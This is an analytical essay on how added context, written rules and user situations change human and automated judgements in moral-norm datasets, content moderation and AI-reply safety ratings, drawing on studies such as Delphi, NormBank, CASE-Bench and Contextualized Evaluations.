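*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the act in its title as an example. On its own, setting a fire sounds dangerous. It becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable if the purpose is revenge. It is also more acceptable on a camping trip, but less so in a field of dry grass, where the fire could easily get out of control.

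If the people setting the fire are firefighters burning the grass on purpose before the wildfire season, most people would now approve. If the wind is also blowing towards a village, they would probably object again. There is no obvious point at which the description is complete. The details don't have fixed weights either, since the dry grass is a reason for the campers not to light a fire but is why the firefighters are lighting one.

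### Which details do people ask for?

Pyatkin et al. asked workers to imagine that a colleague had come to them for advice about a situation. Each worker wrote the question whose answer would help most. The researchers collected five questions for each of 6,425 situations.

More than one worker asked exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. This figure overstates how much the workers differed, because people can ask for the same fact in different words. For "Tipping people decently", all five questions began differently, but three were about the quality of the service. Workers tended to notice obvious gaps in a situation. When told that Jeff ignores a comment and laughs about it with his boss, four out of five asked what the comment was.

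The researchers then trained software to generate such questions. For each question, a second model generated one answer that supported the usual verdict on the act and one that undermined it. Delphi judged the act again with each answer added, and the software received a higher reward the further apart the two verdicts were. For the act of offering someone coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?", because the recipient could be a colleague or a toddler, while the time usually makes little difference to the verdict.

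The measure of distance was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose Delphi gives "good" a probability of 90% and "bad" 10% when the coffee goes to a colleague, and the reverse when it goes to a toddler. The average of the two is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each verdict alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is 0.53 bits. It would be zero if Delphi gave the same probabilities for both answers.

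The researchers removed the software's irrelevant or uninformative questions, then human raters judged the situations and considered the remaining questions. Raters could think of an answer that would support their judgement for 73% of the questions, one that would reverse it for 47%, and both for 44%. Just asking "why" did nearly as well, with a reversing answer for 41% of the questions, so motives seem to matter a great deal.

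These figures show how often people can imagine a fact that would change the judgement, not how often the real facts would change it. Learning that an offer of coffee was made to a toddler reverses the judgement, but if only one offer in a thousand is to a toddler, an annotator who assumes an adult will be wrong about one offer in a thousand. To predict how many labels would change, a researcher needs to know both how common each detail is and how it affects the judgement. Pyatkin and colleagues measured only the effect, and only for details that people imagined.

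Delphi was also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, since the details that changed its verdict often would not have changed a person's. One rival method generated several questions and picked the one that moved Delphi's verdict most. Its simulated answers flipped that verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the main system. But raters could think of an answer that would reverse the judgement for only 37% of its questions, compared with 47% of the main system's.

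### Writing contexts to order

Rao and colleagues used language models to write the contexts. GPT-3 wrote the first batch, a filter trained on human ratings removed the weak ones, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on the rest. The smaller model then wrote new contexts for the next round. The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 everyday acts. About half the contexts are meant to make the act more acceptable, and the rest to make it less acceptable. People judged 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 contexts valid.

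A context could count as valid even if it changed the judgement only slightly. A second score gives a slight change half the weight of a significant one. For the final model's first choice of context, before any filtering, validity was 71% and the second score was 56%. Together, these scores imply that raters saw a significant change in about 41% of the contexts and a slight one in about 30%. For GPT-3, the same calculation gives about 18% and 38%. Single details generated to change a moral judgement therefore often changed it only slightly or failed to change it as intended.

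The raters were judging the change itself, so they could also see what the context was supposed to do. If separate panels had rated the act with and without the context, some of the slight changes might have been too small to distinguish from noise. The acts came from *Social Chemistry 101*, so most were ordinary. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that no context may be able to justify something like genocide, and they left such acts out. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how easily a detail can change the judgement of a serious wrong.

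The model's failures show that one added detail is sometimes not enough to settle a moral judgement. When asked for a context that made offering people money less acceptable, the model generated one in which the recipient was in a vulnerable financial situation. The researchers counted this as an error because helping someone in need is kind. But the offer could also come from someone who wants to buy the recipient's kidney. Without knowing whether the money is a gift or part of an exploitative deal, a reader can't tell whether the recipient's poverty makes the offer better or worse.

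### When people supply the situation

For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues gave human annotators a behaviour and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked them to describe the conditions under which it would be expected, okay or unexpected. The annotators built these conditions from people's roles and attributes, the surroundings and whatever else was going on. For example, spitting is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is checking in. The annotators wrote roughly 70,000 situations, averaging 2.6 conditions per norm.

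Other people checked a sample and found that the conditions could all be true together in 82.5% of the situations, but the label was correct in only 55%. The 55% is much lower than the 85.9% for Rao and colleagues, but their raters had an easier question. It is easier to agree that dry grass makes a fire less acceptable than to agree on whether a campfire there is "okay" or "unexpected".

Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. Their payment scheme may also have contributed, since annotators earned a bonus for every condition they added and so had a reason to add details that didn't matter. Another possible source is the labels, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is rare. An annotator could call an odd but harmless act unexpected, and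 a checker thinking of rules could reasonably disagree.

Situations written by a later version of GPT-3 scored slightly higher, at 61% correct. Ziems and colleagues think the model wrote more typical situations. If so, people agree less about unusual situations even when these are spelled out, and added context is most likely to matter in such situations.

### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi gave its verdicts without any of this context. Ziems and colleagues report that it classed yelling, breathing heavily and asking someone about their sex life as inappropriate. They point out that yelling is fine on a roller coaster, heavy breathing on a running track, and questions about someone's sex life at a medical check-up. The verdict on questions about someone's sex life is a sensible default, and a doctor is an exception to it. But most people who breathe heavily have probably just exerted themselves,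 so Delphi got the typical case wrong, and the missing context does little to excuse it.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole Delphi project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They objected to using its training data as the basis for a system that makes moral judgements, and they questioned the claim that the data represented diverse views. Delphi had been described as a model of "descriptive ethics", the study of what people believe is right, but they considered it an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns what actually is right.

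The demographics of the workers behind *Social Chemistry 101* support the objection about diversity. Forbes and colleagues report that 89% of the 137 workers were white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. The paper presents its rules as norms of English-speaking North America, but a user who typed a question into Delphi would have seen only a verdict.

That is also the strongest reason to accept the point about descriptive ethics. "Most American respondents think this is rude" is a claim about people's beliefs, and a survey could prove it false. "It's rude" is a moral judgement. A system can learn from a survey and still present its answers as moral judgements, and most users will take them that way. (This is separate from the distinction between descriptive and normative labels.)

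Four members of the Delphi team, Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang, Chandra Bhagavatula and Yejin Choi, later worked on *ClarifyDelphi*. There they accept that Delphi judged acts in isolation, citing Talat's group on the importance of context, and acknowledge that Delphi's predictions were inconsistent and its cultural awareness limited. In response, they kept the default verdict and had the software prompt the user for a missing fact. Rao and colleagues, who include Jiang and Choi, add that nobody should use their data or models as moral advice.

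Clarifying questions address the complaint about context well, at least for users who can supply the missing fact. They don't address the complaint about normative ethics, because "it's rude" is still a moral judgement when it follows a question. More context also wouldn't make the annotators' views more diverse.

### Readers who don't believe the story

Moral psychologists have similarly argued about their own experiments, which often use vignettes, or short invented stories. Chelsea Schein's *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments* (2020) points to a gap between how people experience morality and how researchers study it. In daily life, we usually know who did what, where and when, and can often work out why. Participants in experiments have instead judged "poorly guarded trolleys" and strangers with unusual sex lives. Hester and Gray add that asking whether people condemn "shooting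 someone" is very different from asking whether liberals and conservatives condemn a white police officer for shooting a Black suspect.

Readers may supply their own facts even when a vignette contradicts them. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) tested this with a famous story about a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the sex, feel closer because of it, keep it secret and decide not to do it again.

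The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody was harmed. When they interviewed 31 students, most said that the siblings had done wrong, struggled to give a reason and stuck to their judgement anyway. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from feelings rather than reasons. But the students had a good reason if they thought someone might still be hurt.

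Royzman and colleagues first asked 24 students how believable they found four claims about the siblings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Average believability |
|---|---|
| They will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It won't harm their relationship or how they feel about each other | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student rated at least one of the four claims 40 or lower. But the story doesn't guarantee a good long-term outcome, so students who expected trouble later were partly filling in missing information, as annotators do when a text lacks context.

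In the second experiment, the researchers interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer reminded 19 of these 21 about the precautions and told them that no harm had occurred or would occur, but none of the 19 changed their mind. When asked afterwards, all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences.

Five of the seven students who didn't disapprove also expected bad consequences, so that belief alone can't explain the difference in judgement. The students' beliefs about the relationship separate the two groups much better. Six of the seven who didn't disapprove believed the relationship would be unharmed, compared with two of the 21 who disapproved.

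Most of the students who disapproved had also dropped their reasons when the interviewer pushed back, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Like Haidt's students, they looked dumbfounded. When the interviewer pointed out that they still expected harm, they agreed that they shouldn't have given up those reasons. They had accepted the stated facts aloud without believing them. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

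The samples were small, all the participants were students, and the story is unusual. It is also unclear whether the belief in harm came before the disapproval or after it. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who find an act wrong may infer that it must hurt someone. In their third experiment, 53 students judged the siblings first and answered questions about harm four weeks later. Those who didn't believe that the relationship would survive unharmed were again more likely to have disapproved (a correlation of 0.60). The delay made it harder for students to match their answers to their earlier verdict, but the verdict could still have shaped what they believed.

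The effect of added context depends on whether readers disapprove because they expect harm, or expect harm because they disapprove. In the first case, a convincing account of the siblings as happy, close and unashamed thirty years later should change many readers' judgements. In the second, readers will reject that account too. Giving the account to half of a large group of readers, and asking everyone what they believed, would help to tell these explanations apart.

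Annotators don't always believe the context they are given, so they aren't always judging the situation it describes. If they are told that two people trading insults are close friends, they may doubt it and label the exchange as abuse. Researchers can check by asking annotators, after they have given the label, whether they believed the context. Discarding the doubters could leave an unusually trusting group, as may have happened in the experiment with the filmed murder confession.

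### What short descriptions do well

A short vignette can isolate the effect of one detail on a moral judgement. Suppose one group reads that a man knocked a stranger over on purpose, another reads that he did it by accident, and the rest of the text is the same. With random assignment and large enough groups, any difference in the ratings comes from the changed words. Hester and Gray, who criticise vignettes for leaving out race and gender, grant that vignettes have helped to show how intention, causation and harm affect moral judgements.

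A full story from *Scruples* can't by itself show how much one detail changes a moral judgement, because a reader who condemns the narrator may be reacting to the act, to a remark three paragraphs earlier or to the narrator's self-pity. The story also isn't neutral, because the narrator wants to know whether they behaved badly and has chosen what to include.

Short descriptions also suit researchers who want general norms. The rule that it's usually OK not to tip a shop cashier is useful because it leaves out the details of any particular purchase. Forbes and colleagues asked for rules that made sense on their own so that they would apply to new situations. Their dataset is a reasonable source of defaults, as long as nobody treats a default as a judgement of a particular case.

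Changing one detail in a scenario may lead readers to assume several others. When "someone" becomes "a police officer", readers may also imagine an arrest, a threat and a legal right to use force. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, treat moral judgement as categorisation, which suggests that readers may now classify the act as "police work" rather than "a shooting" and make the assumptions that go with that category. The experiment still shows that the word "officer" made a difference, but not which of those assumptions was responsible.

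Researchers could state the assumptions in both versions, for example that the person who was shot had no weapon, but each extra sentence complicates the vignette and gives readers another claim to disbelieve. They could instead start from a real story and change one fact, so that the sick girlfriend has a cold in one version and pneumonia in the other. The severity of her illness might matter a lot in a story where she lives alone and hardly at all in one where her mother is looking after her, so the researchers would need many stories as well as many readers.

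## What changes when annotators are told which rule applies?

An annotator can know all the facts of a case and still not know what standard to judge it by. For example, someone asked whether the shorts in a photo are short may not know that a dress code exists, or that a "yes" will count as a violation of it.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether telling annotators which rule applies changes their judgments. They wrote rules for four settings. Each rule forbade three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them.

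| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violations from listing features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
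| Comments in a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments. One group of participants gave descriptive labels by answering a yes-or-no question about each feature without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant answered "yes" at least once. Another group gave normative labels by reading the rule, saying whether the item broke it, and then marking the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

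Asking people to list features produced more violations in all four settings than asking them to judge violations, though the two methods should logically give the same result. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging a violation.

### Why a list of features produces more violations

Suppose a photo shows a medium-sized dog with a shaggy coat and its mouth open, and a participant who only describes the dog has a 20% chance of saying "yes" to each of three features: large, badly groomed and aggressive. If the three answers are independent, 49% of participants will say "yes" at least once (1 − 0.8³) and so find a violation, although 80% reject each feature.

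If knowing about the rule lowered each chance from 20% to 15%, the share of violations would fall from 49% (1 − 0.8³) to 39% (1 − 0.85³).

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants who are told the rule are less likely to report a violation because they give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. A person who is only describing the dog might call it large if they are more than 50% sure. But if they think that wrongly accusing an owner is twice as bad as missing a violation, they should report one only if they are more than 67% sure (2 / (2 + 1)). Someone who is 60% sure would then call the dog large when describing it but not report a violation, even though they see the dog the same way in both cases.

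The researchers didn't measure how bad participants thought each mistake was, so this explanation is still a guess. They could test it by telling some participants that the owner will get a friendly reminder and others that the owner will have to give up the dog.

### How strong is the evidence?

Balagopalan and colleagues also report the absolute difference between the two groups on each item. It averaged about 10 points for clothes and comments and up to 20 for meals and pets. The 10-point average is weak evidence of a real difference, because if 30% of people would call an item a violation under either question, two panels of 20 would still differ by about 12 points on average. The figures in the table are better evidence because they take direction into account, so chance differences cancel out.

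When the researchers tested each item separately, 37.8% of the meals got significantly different labels, but only 3.5% of the comments did. Up to 5% of items could pass their test by chance, so the result for comments is no evidence that any particular comment's label depended on the question. The test could also miss real differences, because an item that divides people would need a split of roughly 14 votes to 7 to pass. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample with more clear cases.

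A third group answered the feature questions after learning their purpose, for example to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This tested whether people who read the rule judged differently just because they knew more about the situation, since a skirt might count as short at the office but not at a party. The third group's answers still produced significantly different labels from the direct judgements of violation. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10% when participants knew they were checking whether a text was "respectful".

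The third group didn't see the rule either, so people who judged violations differed from that group in two ways. They knew the rule, and they knew they were deciding whether someone had broken it. A fourth group that read the rule but answered only the feature questions would separate the effects of these two differences.

Other checks support the main finding. Neither the wording of the question (whether an item complied with the rule or broke it) nor the order of the tasks (marking the features before or after giving a verdict) made a significant difference. Recruitment was a weaker point because the researchers posted the work for each group in successive batches, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the question. However, the gap remained after the researchers accounted for demographic differences.

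### What classifiers learned from each kind of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on either feature labels or violation labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct judgements of violation. Those trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, switching to violation labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though results varied a lot between training runs.

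The test favoured classifiers trained on violation labels, because their training and test labels came from the same question. That is fair if the software is meant to stand in for a human judge. Reward models could have the same mismatch between their training labels and the judgements they are meant to reproduce. But the test doesn't prove that the more lenient judgement is correct. If a building bans large dogs, someone who lets a large dog pass may have misapplied the rule. The researchers leave open whether people should settle the facts first or start with a verdict and then justify it.

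### Personal opinions and written guidelines

A written rule can also make annotators agree more. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What annotators judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
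| Whether it met the criteria in detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether it met a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Under the short definition, hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members because they belong to it. The definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal opinion, so they probably relied on their own opinions too.

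The guidelines may not fully explain the high agreement in the second group. Annotators in that group were also told to disregard their personal feelings, while those given the short definition were not. Still, that instruction alone is unlikely to have raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. The tweets were also hard cases, since three earlier annotators had split two to one on each one. Guidelines would have less room to improve agreement on clearer material.

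Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general. Asking for opinions suits researchers who want to know how opinions differ, while guidelines suit a company that needs labels to follow its policy. When annotators with guidelines disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the project can fix both problems. Mistakes are harder to identify when annotators give opinions, because they can't easily be told apart from different views. Outsiders can also read a guideline and object to it. But someone has to decide whose view the guidelines should express, and they can get long. The leaked guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages.

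Röttger and colleagues call the approach that asks for opinions "descriptive" because it describes what annotators believe, not which features a post has. Balagopalan and colleagues call both approaches descriptive in a different sense, because annotators assess what a post is like rather than whether it breaks a rule. This seems to overlook that the group with guidelines had the criteria and decided whether each tweet met them, although they weren't told that meeting the criteria would count as a violation.

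A project can show annotators the guideline and ask whether the item breaks it and, if so, which part. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects don't ask which part, so nobody can trace a label back to the guideline behind it.

### The same comment in different forums

In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) studied the rules of 100,000 Reddit forums and found that the rules depend on the community but share some features.

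For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit forums and trained a separate classifier on each forum's decisions. Each classifier then predicted whether its forum would have removed each of the 2.8 million comments. The researchers grouped forums with similar predictions and read samples of the comments to work out which norms those comments broke.

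The study found eight norms that nearly all the forums enforced, including norms against personal attacks and racist or homophobic hate speech. Another 21 applied in some groups of forums, and 15 in individual forums.

The comment "thank you so much for sharing this" breaks a norm in r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, but not in most of the others. The researchers suggest that thanks matter to the person who receives them but add clutter for everyone else following the discussion. An annotator who knows nothing about the forum will accept the comment as polite, because few would guess that such a norm exists. Missing information makes annotators too lenient here, whereas listing features made people too harsh in the experiment on dogs and meals.

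These norms rest on predictions by fairly weak classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed removals and false alarms, was 71.4% on data in which half the comments had been removed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined, partly because they lacked the surrounding conversations and didn't know the forums well. Annotators would have the same trouble, and giving them the written rules would only partly help. The researchers note that about half of Reddit forums have no explicit rules, and that moderators often enforce unwritten norms.

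In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) compared 20,137 removed comments, for which a moderator had named the broken rule, with 31,875 comments that had stayed up under the same posts. The toxicity classifier Perspective missed 42% of the violations, although many were spam or formatting errors, which it isn't designed to detect.

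Park and colleagues trained software to recognise nine types of violation from the comment alone, then added the earlier conversation, the forum's name or both. The name helped most, while the conversation gave mixed results. In one case, a user in a forum about the game World of Warcraft called someone a "stupid idiot". The software classified this as harassment without the forum's name and as incivility with it. The moderator had also classified it as incivility, because the forum has no separate rule on harassment.

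Giving the forum's name corrected 154 false alarms about harassment, 106 of which were comments that broke the incivility rule instead. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which rule moderators cite, rather than which comments they allow.

Another version of the software received the full text of a rule and decided whether the comment broke it. The conversation and the forum's name then helped little, perhaps because the rule already contained most of the useful information. If people work the same way, showing annotators the rule could save them from learning about the whole community. But Park and colleagues tested only software and did not have annotators label the comments with and without the rule.

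### Can a checklist still work?

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgement of hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers one at a time. The questions include whether a text targets a protected group, contains a slur or threatens harm. Another is whether the speaker endorses the hateful message or is quoting it, reporting it or joking.

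The system resembles the feature lists that produced too many violations, but it doesn't count every "yes" as hate speech. A decision tree, which is a series of branching questions, learns from an existing dataset which combinations of answers people labelled as hate. A text with a slur can still be classified as "not hate" if the speaker is only quoting. If the dataset's annotators gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, the tree can learn some of their leniency. The finding by Balagopalan and colleagues therefore counts against checklists where any "yes" is a violation, but not directly against this one.

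It does point to a weakness, though, because the tree must give the same verdict to every case with the same pattern of answers, so any leniency applies to all of them. If a checklist asked whether a dog is large, a Great Dane and a dog just over the size limit would both get a "yes", but a person would be more likely to let the second one pass. Recording how confident the model was in each answer would preserve this difference. The tree's strictness also comes from the dataset, so its verdicts may not fit a platform's policy that the annotators never saw.

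The published results can't show whether the checklist reports too many violations, because Girón and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. A system could call nearly everything hateful and still get a perfect AUC, as long as it ranked the hateful texts highest. A better test would give people a written policy, ask them directly whether each text breaks it, and count how often the checklist finds violations that they don't.

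In 37 of 40 comparisons, the checklist did better than asking the same model directly whether a text was hateful. But the checklist method also included worked examples, explanations and a decision tree trained on labelled data, which the direct question lacked. The researchers also trained models on the labels without a checklist and tested both methods on datasets that neither had trained on. The checklist had the higher average AUC in only eight of 24 comparisons.

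A checklist also can't supply context that the model lacks. One disputed comment uses the n-word to say that people "be dirty" in real life, and ends with "on my kidss". Its label in the dataset is "not hateful", which Girón and colleagues call a clear mistake because they see a racial slur and a demeaning stereotype. But the comment reads naturally as African American English for "people really do behave treacherously, I swear on my children". The model misread it the same way in three separate answers, which were that the comment contained a slur, that the speaker endorsed the insult and that the words were dehumanising.

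## Do ratings of AI replies change when the rater sees the user's situation?

Whether an AI system's reply is acceptable can depend on who receives it, whereas a forum's rules apply to everyone who posts there. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Is coffee good for you?" A reply that praises antioxidants and mental alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. A rater who sees only the question and the reply doesn't know whether the user has high blood pressure.

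### Harmful-looking requests in two contexts

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 requests that look harmful with two contexts, one intended to make answering safe and one intended to make it unsafe. For example, a question about picking locks could come from a locksmith's apprentice or from someone standing outside a stranger's flat.

The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, as summarised in *Can LLMs keep a secret?* by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. In an example from *CI-Bench* (2024), an AI assistant books a medical appointment and sends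 the user's medical history to the clinic, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality. Most people would object if the assistant sent the same history to the user's employer.

When an AI system answers a question, the natural sender is the system and the recipient is the user. The scheme requires whoever writes a context to state who the recipient is and on what terms they get the answer, which a vague phrase like "for research" would leave open. But the two contexts for a request can differ in several of these details at once, so comparing them doesn't show which detail mattered. Sun and colleagues store each detail separately in their data, so a follow-up study could easily change one at a time.

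About 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations of request and context. The researchers calculated beforehand how many workers they would need to detect a difference. Panels of this size also disagree by chance much less often than small ones. If 30% of annotators would call an item unsafe, two panels of 21 would disagree about 5% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for two panels of three.

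Context had a "substantial and significant" influence on the workers' judgements (p < 0.0001). The p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is a poor measure of the size of the shift. If the test compared all the votes in one condition (roughly 9,450) with as many in another, a difference of three percentage points would have been enough to produce it. A more useful measure would be the share of requests for which the majority vote changed from "safe" to "unsafe" between the two contexts. Even that wouldn't show how often context matters for real users, because the researchers wrote the contexts to elicit opposite judgements.

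The published items also contain a request and a context but no reply, so the workers had to imagine the reply. A worker might vote "safe" after picturing a general explanation of how locks work, or "unsafe" after picturing step-by-step instructions. Context could have changed the reply they imagined as well as their view of the user.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists how often seven language models, all now old, gave the same verdict as the human majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most often, at 89%, and GPT-4o least often, at 78%. According to Sun and colleagues, some commercial models differed from people mainly in safe contexts, where people thought it was fine to answer.

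These percentages don't show how well the models used the context. A model that ignored it would give both versions of a request the same verdict. That verdict would match the human majority on exactly one version if the majority changed with the context, and could match on both if the majority stayed the same. If the majority changed on 40% of the requests, the model could still match it on up to 80% of the versions.

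### When raters play the user

In another experiment, the user's motive made almost no difference to people's ratings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants each rated eight chatbot replies to neutral-sounding questions, such as a request for classic jokes. With each question, participants read either a benign motive (collecting jokes for a light-hearted book) or a malicious one (finding jokes to rework into something offensive). The replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

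Participants preferred full answers whatever the user's motive. The motive also had a negligible effect on their ratings of whether a reply was ethically appropriate, which depended mainly on whether the reply matched what they expected.

The two experiments put people in different roles. Sun and colleagues' workers judged someone else's request, whereas these participants read instructions such as "You are a humorist" and then said how satisfied or frustrated they felt. A person playing a user who wants offensive jokes will naturally be annoyed by a refusal. Their requests were also much milder, and a few offensive jokes may not have seemed worth refusing. An experiment could measure how much the role matters by showing everyone the same replies and motives, with some people responding as users and others as outside raters.

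### Which of two replies is better?

Reward data often consists of choices between two replies, and Malaviya and colleagues tested whether context changes those choices. They took 3,580 questions from five datasets used to compare language models and had three models pick out the questions that needed more context. All three picked the same 1,881.

The added context was a set of follow-up questions and answers. For the coffee question, the system might ask, "Do you have hypertension?" and the user might reply, "Yes." Language models wrote these exchanges, on average about nine for each original question. People checked a sample of the follow-up questions, and most of the checkers considered about 76% of them important.

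The researchers then compared three pairs of models from 2024 under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, both had it. Three people judged each pair of replies, covering 100 questions for each pair of models in each condition. Five language models also judged replies to the full set of questions. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first and second model in each pair. The rest were ties.

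| Models | Who had the context | Human raters | Automated raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | Nobody | 40.2 to 48.8 | 39.1 to 53.0 |
| | Raters only | 40.9 to 50.5 | 53.7 to 46.0 |
| | Raters and models | 52.8 to 33.0 | 68.1 to 31.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B | Nobody | 58.8 to 37.5 | 47.4 to 47.1 |
| | Raters only | 45.9 to 36.5 | 44.9 to 54.6 |
| | Raters and models | 55.6 to 24.4 | 75.3 to 24.5 |
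| Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large | Nobody | 38.8 to 54.1 | 55.2 to 39.2 |
| | Raters only | 36.7 to 50.0 | 46.7 to 52.9 |
| | Raters and models | 49.4 to 34.5 | 63.9 to 35.9 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can flip the ranking of two models. But giving context to human raters alone did not change which model won in any of the three pairs. GPT-4o still trailed Gemini-1.5-Flash when only the raters had the context, and moved ahead when both models also used it to tailor their replies. The raters were then judging different replies, so the reversal may just mean that GPT-4o was better at using the extra information.

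Automated raters, by contrast, switched which model they preferred in all three pairs when given the context, although the lead without context was tiny in the Claude and Llama comparison. The researchers suggest that automated raters check whether a reply satisfies each stated detail and so magnify small differences, while people call a tie when they find both replies good enough.

The human samples were small. The percentages imply that GPT-4o won 33 to 40 with no context and 38 to 47 when only the raters saw the context, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The total can also stay stable while individual ratings change in opposite directions, as happened with the invented conversations about eight social groups. For example, learning about the user's blood pressure could turn one rater against GPT-4o's answer on coffee, while another detail could lead a rater to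 prefer its answer to a different question.

Human raters agreed with each other slightly more when they, but not the models, saw the context. Agreement was 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 75% with it. The increase ranged from 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, and was never statistically significant. Agreement here means the share of votes that match the majority, which is high for small panels even when people guess. Three people who tossed coins to choose between two replies would average 75%, because all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of the three would agree otherwise. The raters could also vote for a tie, which lowers the score that guessing would produce, but they still often disagreed about which reply was better.

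Much of the gain appears to have come from fewer three-way splits, in which one person preferred the first reply, one preferred the second and one called a tie. These fell from 53 to 32 of the 300 comparisons, while unanimous votes rose only from 77 to 93.

The procedure may explain part of the gain. Raters with context had to check both replies against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference, while raters without context gave only a preference. A checklist can make raters agree more by directing them to the same features, even if other features matter more to the user. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the context, researchers could show some raters the context without making them check each detail.

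Context did change the reasons raters gave. Both people and automated raters cited style, length or tone less often, by about five to seven percentage points, and cited relevance and correctness more often. This is a modest sign of better construct validity, because a rater who knows nothing about the user can judge little except how well the reply reads.

Malaviya and colleagues also used an automated rater to score how well GPT-4o's default replies suit different kinds of user. The scores were higher for Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged people. They correlated moderately with human ratings for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but poorly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is weak. If the pattern holds, default replies suit the kind of person people tend to assume a stranger is, and a rater who imagines the same typical user won't notice that a reply fails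 someone else.

### Advice for people at higher risk

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's language model o3 rated the same advice on health or money as much less safe when it was given a vulnerable user's situation. No people rated the replies, so the result covers only automated ratings.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have little income, large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help. A judge scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the person in a profile.

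| User | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | About 5 |
| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

The scores are approximate averages on a scale where 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". For people at low risk, the generic score was about right or slightly too strict, so leaving out the profile mainly hid risks to vulnerable users.

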